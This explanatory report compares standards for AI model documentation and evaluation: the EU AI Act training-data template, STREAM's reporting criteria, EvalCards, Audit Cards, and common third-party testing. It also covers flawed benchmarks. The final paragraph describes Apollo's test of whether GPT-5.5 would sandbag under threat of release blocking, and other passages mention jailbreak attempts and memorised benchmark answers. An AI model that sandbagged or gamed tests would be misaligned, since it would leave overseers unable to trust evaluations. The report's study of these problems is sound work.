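Some of these entries contain counting rules. A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of one type, such as text, that went into the model. The developer must measure the dataset after filtering and may not split it to get below the threshold. For web pages, the developer must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped two million domains would have to list 200,000, while a smaller one would list only 1,000. These rules don't restrict what a developer may train on, though following them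 requires decent records.

The ranges for data size are much coarser than those in the confidential form. The ranges for text are under a billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Developers may instead give an approximate size in another unit.

Both the legislature and the Commission chose to make much of the rest narrative. A recital in the AI Act's preamble, which explains the law's aims, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed" and for a template that lets developers answer in narrative form. For example, a developer can describe the websites it scraped as news, forums and government portals without stating how much data came from each.

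The Commission dealt with trade secrets by varying how much detail its template requires for different kinds of data. The template requires little about licensed data because the rightsholders, as parties to the licences, already know about them. That reasoning is weaker where an intermediary licensed the works of many authors, some of whom may not know who received their writing. The template requires more about public datasets because they are not secret. It does not require a list of individual works or the exact mix of sources, which could help a rival copy a training method.

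Because of these limits, some websites are too small to appear among the main domains. The Commission recommends that developers tell the owners of these websites on request whether they scraped a given domain, but this is voluntary.

### What developers published

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported the first test of the template in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They assessed every summary they could find, breaking the template down into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider had given its name and whether it had given contact details. Each check belonged to one of six criteria. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension made up a usefulness score.

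An answer earned one point if it was sufficient, half a point if it was partly so, and nothing otherwise, with more weight for the more important questions. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it. They found four documents labelled as public summaries, plus a similar file from Microsoft:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
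| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's file left out whole sections, including the one on user data. Microsoft answered one yes-or-no question about training data by stating that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. But the file was titled only "Data Summary", and Microsoft did not claim in it to meet the EU requirement. Microsoft had also released Phi-4 in December 2024, and the law gives developers until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that reached the market before August 2025. The file would be a poor public summary, but it does not show that Microsoft broke the law.

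The high scores also need careful reading, because the grades mostly measure how well each developer filled in the template. The template requires very little about licensed data, so Bria, which trained its model only on such data, could earn an A for usefulness while revealing few details of it. The researchers also treated optional fields as compulsory, to reward fuller answers. They worked from the published documents, so a developer that left out an awkward dataset could still have scored well.

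Although the summaries shared a common template, Blankvoort and colleagues found them hard to compare and score consistently because developers presented the same information in very different forms. They blamed the narrative structure and thought more structured questions, or firmer guidance on what each answer should contain, would have made the work much simpler.

The larger problem was that there were so few summaries. The researchers first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article from March 2026, they reported that leading developers had still published no summaries, although some had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it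 until August 2026. The researchers suspected companies were taking advantage of the delay. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

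The first requests for information went out three weeks later, on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

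One group of requests concerned safety and security and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. Those companies had to provide the missing summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Many developers had therefore still not published a summary a year after the duty began. It is unclear from the requests whether Google or OpenAI had, because a company could avoid the second group of requests either by publishing or by talking to the AI Office.

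The Commission announced the requests on 1 September. They are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and one for companies building on a model to report problems. That last channel matters for the documentation form because those companies are the readers most likely to notice a missing or useless answer.

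### Common questions with open answers

A weaker kind of common format sets the questions but lets companies answer in prose. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework of this kind in February 2025. Companies can use it to show how they apply the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI, which the G7 adopted in 2023. Participation is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged to take part.

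The OECD framework is a questionnaire in seven parts, on subjects such as identifying risks, securing systems and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Companies mostly answer for the whole organisation rather than for a particular model. If two developers are asked how they identify risks, one may describe a committee and the other a series of tests. Readers learn that both addressed the subject, and perhaps something about how each company works, but they have no common measure for comparing the answers. The questionnaire also has no fields for a given model's parameters or training compute.

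The OECD publishes the responses, so anyone can read them side by side. The EU's form yields facts that are easier to compare, but most of them go only to authorities and business customers. The public template for training data falls between the two, with a few fixed quantities and a lot of prose.

### Burden, secrecy and coarse answers

Common fields create paperwork, which the drafters tried to limit by recommending word limits, allowing "N/A" where an item does not apply, and giving small companies shorter lists of domains. A company that modifies someone else's model need only document its modification. Developers of older models may leave gaps in the training summary if the information would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided they explain why. Most open-source models are exempt from the code's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

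Blankvoort and colleagues add the practical reply that if small teams can publish good summaries, well-funded laboratories can too. This is fairly convincing about the labour involved but less so about the legal risk. Projects that set out to be open have little to hide, while a company that scraped a large part of the web may, by publishing a summary, provide evidence to people who want to sue it. Helping rightsholders enforce their claims is one of the summary's stated purposes, so the Commission could hardly remove that risk without defeating that purpose.

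Developers also worry that disclosure might show rivals how they built their models. The drafters' main answer was to give each reader only the precision that reader needs, so the AI Office sees exact sizes and other companies see ranges. Authorities must also keep what they receive confidential and protect it against theft. These safeguards seem strong, and they make it harder to justify withholding facts from the AI Office. But they don't give outside researchers access to the same facts, which researchers might use to catch mistakes that an official would miss.

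The objection that the fields are too coarse is harder to answer. The form's example of a training set has 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which is above the highest threshold in the public template. If leading models are generally trained on that much data, their developers will all tick the same box. The Commission answers that the public summary serves people who want to exercise their legal rights, and that developers may disclose more than the template requires. A novelist who wants to know whether a model learned from a particular website does not need an exact token count, but a researcher studying how the amount of data affects performance does.

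More detailed numbers would not satisfy every critic. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that summaries of a dataset's contents will not produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind the dataset stay hidden. The documentation form covers some of this, with fields for how the developer selected and processed its data and why it made its main training choices. But the public sees none of those answers, and companies building on the model see only the description of data processing.

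The European Parliament also called for stronger transparency in a resolution on copyright and generative AI, as the European Commission (2026) noted in its reply. Blankvoort and colleagues propose modest changes, such as more structured questions, a guide to what each field should contain and a central website for all the summaries. The Commission can revise the template in light of experience, and most of these changes would place little burden on developers. It has less freedom to replace the longer descriptions with numbers and tick boxes because, under the recital, the template should allow narrative answers.

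## The case for common fields: describing evaluations

Test results are harder to report in a standard form than a parameter count, because each developer chooses its own tests and often writes some of them. But developers can still answer a common list of questions about whichever tests they run, such as how many tasks each test contains, which tools the model had and how well people do on it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed list of this kind for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team that wrote it includes staff of METR and SecureBio, which test AI models, and Bommasani, who also worked on the EU's form. They revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and frontier AI companies.

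STREAM's criteria cover only how a test is reported. A developer can earn full marks for a badly designed test if its report gives readers enough information to see that the test is bad. The report itself must contain that information. For example, if the researchers who built a benchmark measured how human experts do on it, a developer gets credit for that figure only if its own report includes it.

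### What the 28 criteria ask

For each of STREAM's 28 criteria, a report earns half a point for giving the minimum information and a full point for giving the further information as well. The table condenses the criteria and merges a few related ones. Developers can answer the criteria on interpretation once for the whole report, but most of the others apply to each test separately.

| Subject | Half a point | Full point |
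|---|---|---|
| **Relevance:** purpose | The ability tested and the threat it bears on | Why the test suits that ability, and its main limits |
| What a score can show | Whether it could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | The score ranges that would show this, and whether the developer set them beforehand |
| Example | One test item with an answer | Whether the item is typical |
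| **Test:** size | Number of items used | How the developer chose them, if it left some out |
| Format | Multiple choice, short answer and so on | Unusual scoring, and departures from the designer's method |
| Answer key | Who wrote it, or how | Any quality checks |
| Human graders (3 criteria) | Their qualifications, their instructions, whether they agreed | Their number and recruitment, how they settled disputes, a measure of agreement |
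| AI grader (3 criteria) | Which model, its instructions, whether anyone checked it | Changes to the model, a sample prompt, a measure of agreement |
| **Elicitation:** version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether it released any of them | An estimate of the gap in ability, if it tested only other versions |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and any attempts to get round them | How thorough those attempts were |
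| Methods | Prompts, sampling, tools, harness | The same in detail, with limits on time or tokens |
| **Results:** score | A suitable statistic, such as the average | Why the developer chose it |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar | Number of runs |
| Other conditions | Results with different safeguards or tools, or a statement that there are none | Clear figures, or a reason for having none |
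| **Baseline:** human (3 criteria) | Who took part, their scores, their time and resources | Their recruitment and motivation, the uncertainty, differences from the model's test |
| No human baseline (2 criteria) | The reason, and another point of comparison | Support for both |
| **Interpretation:** conclusion | The risk verdict and its effect on decisions | How much each piece of evidence counted |
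| Falsification | What results would have changed the verdict | Whether the developer registered this beforehand |
| Forecast | How performance may improve in the coming months | The reasons, and when a model might reach the next threshold |
| Time | Some statement of how long staff had to consider the results | A rough figure |
| Disagreement | Whether there was any | What it was about and how the developer handled it |

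Some tests give good evidence in only one direction. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices with an undergraduate science background score 60%. Answering such questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is much weaker evidence, and more testing is needed. If a developer sets out before the test how it will interpret each range of scores, it can't quietly change the ranges after seeing the result.

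The criteria on format and scoring help readers notice when two tests share a name but differ in difficulty. OpenAI, for example, changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to written answers to make it harder and more realistic. Human graders can disagree about written answers, so STREAM's criteria include reporting a measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree completely and around 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. AI graders may favour answers from their own model family.

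A model can also score low because it refused to answer rather than because it lacked the knowledge. Testing a version without safeguards helps, but the training that removes them can also damage performance. In two of OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, the version with safeguards did better than the one without. STREAM therefore asks developers to report which version they tested and how they handled refusals.

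To earn even half a point for its elicitation methods, developer B, whose model is as capable as A's, would have to reveal that its 75% counts success on either of two attempts, but it would not have to give its score for first attempts. The criterion on other conditions concerns changes such as different safeguards or tools, and McCaslin and colleagues say a different sampling strategy usually isn't enough to meet it. B could therefore earn full marks without giving readers a figure to compare with A's 50%.

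Most of STREAM calls for descriptions of method, the third of the five levels of prescription, and a few fields call for numbers, such as the number of items. The developer still chooses the test, the prompts and the statistic. A few criteria presuppose an experiment, such as a study of how experts perform, but a developer that hasn't run one can often give a reason instead.

### An invented model and its grade

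McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text for every criterion, much of it about an imaginary model called Apex 2.7. Several of the samples together show what a full entry might contain, though they don't all fit a single test.

The developer of Apex worries about novices with around $15,000 who want to synthesise a dangerous biological agent. It tests one version of the model without safeguards and the final version with them. In ten runs of a benchmark, the final version averages 47.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%.

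With this much detail, a reader can check the statistics. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5.1 points, close to the 5.2 in the entry. The check is useful because another sample describes the same average as a "mean of 5 runs". Five runs would give a margin of about 7.2 points, so the correct number of runs is probably ten.

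The developer also reports what happened when it tried harder to bring out the model's ability:

| Harness and limits | Sampling | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average over runs | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) |
| Additional scaffolding, standard limits | Average over runs | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) |
| Additional scaffolding, more time and tokens | Best of five | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) |

Fifteen experts with relevant doctorates average 62% (interval 51.7% to 72.3%). Apex scores well below that average in the standard setup and slightly above it in the most generous one.

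This could affect the developer's rating of Apex, currently "Medium Risk", which means closer monitoring but no delay to its release. The developer would have chosen a higher rating if at least three of five conditions had held. One condition is that the model beats the expert average on two or more benchmarks. This benchmark counts towards that condition at 63.7% but not at 47.3%, and the sample rule doesn't specify which score to use. Even an entry written to show good practice can leave out a detail that affects the decision.

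Readers also learn that the safety team had two weeks to discuss the results and that three of its eight core members disagreed with the interpretation. One wanted a higher rating as a precaution, another wanted more adversarial testing, and the third thought the forecast of future ability was too conservative. Outside experts supported the majority by two votes to one. These details don't change the score, but a regulator can see from them that the case was close.

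An assessor grades a report by giving it one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. A report gets half a point if it includes all the minimum information, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the additional information. Additional information can't make up for a gap in the minimum. For example, a report gets half a point for uncertainty if it gives a confidence interval but not the number of runs, and nothing if it gives the number of runs but no interval or other measure of uncertainty.

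At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to a single test, because a developer normally uses either human graders or an AI grader, and either has a human baseline or lacks one. The criteria for graders do not apply to a multiple-choice test, which leaves 20, or 19 if there is no human baseline.

McCaslin and colleagues hold that a report that falls short on any criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests independently. That seems too strict for some criteria. A report that omits how long the safety team had to consider its results is less complete, but a reader could still examine the tests. Leaving out the elicitation methods does much more harm, yet either omission lowers the score by at most one point.

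### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports with the STREAM standard: OpenAI's on o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June). All three appeared before STREAM, so the comparison shows what developers disclosed without it, not whether they followed it.

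Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They had helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were not neutral about them. They acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

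For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in one of the reports met the minimum. For eight, at least one earned full marks. These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and no single test came close to them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's highest count for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

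Each developer also left out useful information that a competitor included. All three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting. Google gave confidence intervals for its results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

The Gemini report shows how much a missing baseline matters. Google compared the model only with its own earlier ones, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its level was worrying. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from published research. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the virology comparison is uneven because the experts had to find every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to pick only one. Filling a gap in a report with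 a figure from another source can easily create this problem.

OpenAI also used the easier, pick-one format, and disclosed this. In that format, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues think the easier version may have reached its ceiling. They would have liked OpenAI to explain how its choice of format could affect the results, although SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. A fuller explanation might have made readers wary of the tie, but finding the nine-point gap required a second test.

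Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. Reed and colleagues single out three of them:

- **Example test items.** None of the reports included a sample question. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps for making them. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether it asked the model to recall facts or to plan.
- **Elicitation conditions.** Many reports give basic information, but none of these three gave enough detail for a reader to judge whether more effort would have raised the scores.
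- **Conditions that would have changed the verdict.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain what combination of results would have led to a different risk level.

Developers may have had reasons for these omissions. A published question could leak into the training data of later models, and a detailed account of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues reply that one example carries much less risk than a whole benchmark, and that an outsider could check the elicitation in confidence. They do accept that developers may reasonably prefer to reach a verdict by weighing all the evidence together, so they ask only for an indicative list of worrying results, which the developer could later revise.

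The comparison covers three reports from a few months in 2025, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison. The results therefore probably make the industry's reporting at the time look better than it was. They are also a poor guide to current practice, because every developer involved has since released newer models, and Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

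### Shorter cards and wider checklists

STREAM covers one kind of test for one kind of risk in great depth. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter summary that covers general ability as well as safety. Developers would display an EvalCard (separate from the Evaluation Cards project) wherever people download or use a model. The card lists the input and output types and the languages tested, then gives each benchmark a row.

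Developers choose the benchmarks, but for each one they must name the ability it tests and the metric. They must also report a "zero-shot" result (from a prompt without worked examples) and may add results from other kinds of prompt. Dhar and colleagues want the zero-shot column to give readers a common basis for comparison. This requirement comes closer to prescribing a method than most of STREAM does, because a developer that has only tested its model with worked examples would have to run the benchmark again without them.

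Dhar and colleagues' sample card for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has zero-shot results for only three of nine ability benchmarks. For a set of school mathematics problems, the published score of 85.1 came from a prompt with eight worked examples, so the zero-shot column is blank. The safety section gives a single average over six datasets, which could hide a bad result on one of them. Although OLMo 2 is unusually well documented, Dhar and colleagues still had to search through other papers to find out which metrics its developers had used.

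The card has no columns for confidence intervals, human scores, tools or time limits. A shared zero-shot column wouldn't make A's and B's scores comparable, because both could leave worked examples out of their prompts and still allow different numbers of attempts. A careful metric label would at least show the difference. Dhar and colleagues kept the card simple so that small developers could fill it in and non-experts could understand it, but they have not yet tested whether either group can.

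*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people and circumstances behind a test. It uses "audit" for any formal evaluation, including a developer's own. Its checklist covers who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, whether they had conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. It also asks testers to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

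Some of these questions matter a great deal to the result but get little attention in the other two formats. A team with two days and ordinary user access may miss an ability that a team with two months and access to the model's internals would find. A tester who hopes for more work from the developer may be reluctant to publish unfavourable results. However, Staufer and colleagues describe the checklist as a flexible guide, with no compulsory answers, and expect some questions not to apply.

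They also used it to assess 20 evaluation reports published from 2023 to early 2025 by AI companies, government institutes and METR. Each report received a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how thoroughly it covered each of nine subjects. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had evaluated (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on conflicts of interest and similar matters (0.15). None explained what changes would make its findings out of date.

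Reporting varied even within one company. Four Google DeepMind documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of publication. The three-point scale is crude, and the researchers scored reports against their own checklist, which the reports' writers had never seen. But the scale is unlikely to explain the very low scores for access and conflicts of interest, since a brief mention earned a 1 and a thorough account earned a 2, even if the details were unflattering.

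Staufer and colleagues also interviewed people who design, write or use evaluations. Some said that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level, and that other evaluators currently find the reports more useful. Longer lists of fields may therefore help specialists first, and officials only if a specialist interprets the answers.

### Details too dangerous to publish

Publishing every detail of a test for dangerous abilities can spread harmful information. A test question printed in full might name a pathogen and a way to make it more harmful, and a full account of elicitation might show readers how to defeat the model's safeguards. STREAM therefore lets developers withhold such details from the public without losing points. They must say in the report that they gave the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must provide a statement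 about the withheld material.

Developers can also publish only part of the information. The sample question in STREAM asks for a protocol to enhance an unnamed characteristic of an unnamed pathogen. The answer keeps its outline, but a note replaces about 600 words of laboratory steps. Readers can still see that the test requires a long technical answer rather than a choice between four options. The entry places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty, but only relative to other questions in the same test. If another developer describes its own hidden question in the same way, outsiders cannot tell which test is harder.

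Attempts to get round safeguards raise a similar problem. Apex's developer reports 47 jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and 240 hours of work on these and other methods. Another developer might report the same numbers for much weaker techniques. Apex's developer also counts tests of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence for its verdict, but it cannot describe them in detail, so public readers can't reconstruct how it reached that verdict.

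An outsider's statement makes up for some of this. For elicitation, STREAM and Reed and colleagues recommend that the outsider vouch for the rigour of the work or confirm that it followed best practice, rather than attest only that the report is truthful. This is more useful to the public, but one institute might approve a week of elicitation while another insists on two months, and both reports would show the same approval.

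STREAM's grades also don't show whether a developer disclosed its methods publicly or privately. A developer that publishes its full elicitation methods and one that shows them only to a government institute can both receive a full point, although the public can compare only the first developer's methods with anyone else's.

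## The case for common tests

Even if developers A and B publish every detail of their hacking tests, readers cannot compare the two models under the same conditions until somebody runs the same test on both, as SecureBio did for o3 and o1. Supporters of common tests therefore want a standard to fix the tasks, settings and scoring, and would prefer that someone other than the developer run the test.

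A common test could suit secretive developers better than a long list of reporting fields would. The tester can publish its own settings while the developer keeps its internal methods private, and readers don't have to account for differences in companies' prompts when they compare scores. The test also measures only what the finished model does, so developers can train it however they like.

### Two proposals for outside testing

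In *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, Benjamin Arnav (2026) proposes that third parties run the tests that developers report when they release a model. While writing OpenAI's announcement that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified, a leading coding benchmark, he found that test settings differed greatly between companies, and sometimes between releases from the same company. He attributes some of this to haste. For example, if technical faults spoil three of ten planned runs just before a launch, a company may report an average of five rather than start again.

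Under his plan, a developer would give an outside tester access to a nearly final model at least a week before release and choose which benchmarks to run. The tester would use standard settings and commit to publishing the results at launch. If the developer wanted to use its own harness, the tester could run the benchmarks both ways and report both scores. Companies could also share their private tests for use on competitors' models.

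The plan would fix the settings and the tester but let developers choose the benchmarks. A developer could therefore skip a benchmark on which it expected a rival to score higher.

Arnav's main precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that no car could earn the top rating, and five months later a Volvo did. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. He also points to accounting, where the US adopted common rules after the Great Depression exposed misleading company accounts, and in 2002 set up a board to oversee auditors.

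These precedents support different levels of prescription. Euro NCAP specifies the whole test, which is the fifth level. Accounting rules are closer to the fourth level, a counting rule, because companies still prepare their own figures. Crash testing also has an advantage over AI testing, because a car designed around a known crash test has still withstood a crash, whereas a model may answer exam questions correctly only because its training data contained the answers.

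Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful tester in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He wants the US to create a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would write test protocols, look for signs of deception, and work with government agencies and national laboratories on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Benchmark scores, rather than training compute, would determine which models count as frontier models.

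Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the US. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped to have the body operating before the end of the year.

Hassabis would standardise how models are measured but mostly not how the results are presented, which is almost the reverse of the EU's documentation form. He would only encourage developers to publish model cards, and he doesn't specify their layout. He also doesn't say whether the body would publish scores, so officials might be able to compare models in detail while everyone else learned only which ones had passed.

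Developers would remain free to run their own tests, but having to pass the common ones could restrict how they build models. Hassabis suggests checking that companies watermark AI-generated images and that models produce text people can read to follow their reasoning. A developer whose model reasoned more efficiently in some unreadable form might have to change it to pass.

### Compulsory, voluntary or independent

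A common test can exist without a law behind it. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory test | A public body, or a private one under public supervision | Any additional tests; training too, unless the model must pass |
| Voluntary common test, reported beside the developer's own | The developer or an outside tester, with agreed settings | Whether to take part, and all its other tests |
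| Independent testing | A research institute or the benchmark's owner | All of its own training, testing and reporting |

Only a mandatory test prevents a company from opting out when it expects a bad result. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but called for a clear path to compulsory ones and for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. A law could require a common test without setting a pass mark, so that readers could compare models and developers would still be free to release them.

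Under a voluntary arrangement, B could still report its 75% for either of two attempts, with its 50% for first attempts printed next to it. Arnav suggests that companies start by agreeing on settings for public benchmarks and jointly publishing results for current and older models. He admits they have little incentive to do this, because impressive new numbers attract attention. But he thinks that once one company accepts outside testing, its competitors' refusals will stand out, and that large customers could require such testing before signing contracts.

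Once a model is publicly available, independent testers can apply a common test without agreement among developers. For example, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tests models on a coding benchmark using the same set-up for each. But such results arrive too late to inform the decision to release the model. Arnav also observes that people usually cite the companies' numbers rather than the independent ones.

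Voluntary common tests and independent testing both add comparable figures while leaving developers free to use their own methods. Even supporters of common tests have some reason to value that freedom, because new kinds of test usually start out unstandardised. Princeton University describes one example, CRUX, in which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and others set AI agents open-ended tasks, such as creating an iPhone app from scratch.

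### When the common test is wrong

A fault in a common test can mislead readers about every model at once, whereas a fault in one developer's private test misleads them only about that developer's models. Widely used benchmarks have a poor recent record.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a fault in real open-source software and asks it to write a fix without seeing the automatic checks the fix must pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable version of an earlier one. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, three to each problem, and the final set contained 500.

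In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks required the code to be written in a particular way and so rejected correct fixes. For example, one set of checks required a function named "get_annotation" that the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features missing from the description.

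OpenAI picked these problems because a strong model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the announcement was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement in programming ability.

A model could exceed that ceiling if it had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a feature that the hidden checks required and that came from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material. Each could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for some tasks.

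OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some checks were too strict, as before, while others were so weak that incomplete fixes passed. The Center for AI Safety's uniform set-up uses the same benchmark, and running every model the same way doesn't fix the faulty tasks.

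OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so its verdicts on them deserve some scrutiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, particularly open-source ones, look better. Although OpenAI published examples that others can check, including evidence against its own model, a competitor is an awkward choice to decide when everyone should stop using a test.

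The research organisation Epoch AI found many mistakes in FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult problems written by mathematicians, even though mathematics should be easier to mark than software. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

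The corrections raised all models' scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a brief summary of Epoch's announcements. If that is right, the faulty version still ranked models fairly well by mathematical ability but was a poor measure of how good each one was. This matters for Hassabis's plan because, if a score of 50% made a model a frontier model, correcting the answer key could move an unchanged model from 45% to 55% and bring it under the rules. Contamination is a bigger threat to rankings, since one developer's training data may contain more of the answers than another's.

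Epoch AI has since tried to avoid faulty answer keys. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 mathematical conjectures stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Epoch cautions that the 18 statements it had AI translate into Lean may contain mistakes. Few other subjects allow this kind of checking. Advice on making a biological weapon, for example, can't be checked this way.

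### Holding tasks back and replacing them

Developers have a strong incentive to train their models to do well on a test that everyone reports, and they can do so by accident if their training data includes the test's tasks. The usual remedy is to keep the tasks secret. Epoch keeps all but 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems private, and Hassabis wants the standards body to eventually write tests without the developers' help.

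Secrecy has its own problems. OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, so one of the developers being compared can see part of the test. Outsiders can't check a private benchmark for errors as they can a public one, so they depend on its owner to find them. A tester that runs secret questions through a developer's servers also needs an assurance that the developer won't save them.

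Revising a common test regularly limits the damage from leaks and errors, and it weakens the objection that the test soon goes out of date. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter at first, replacing those that have become too easy. But a model that scores 60% on the spring test and one that scores 65% on the summer test may be equally capable. Euro NCAP handles this by marking ratings from different periods as incomparable. AI testers can sometimes do better by running older models on the new test, if the developer still makes those models available.

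A model may recognise even a secret or brand-new test as a test, and might then deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still scored 99.6% or more on all three tasks. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it was aware of being tested, compared with none in versions without the threat. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company's guidance for outside testers, treats the result as reassuring about the model's behaviour but warns against reading too much into it.

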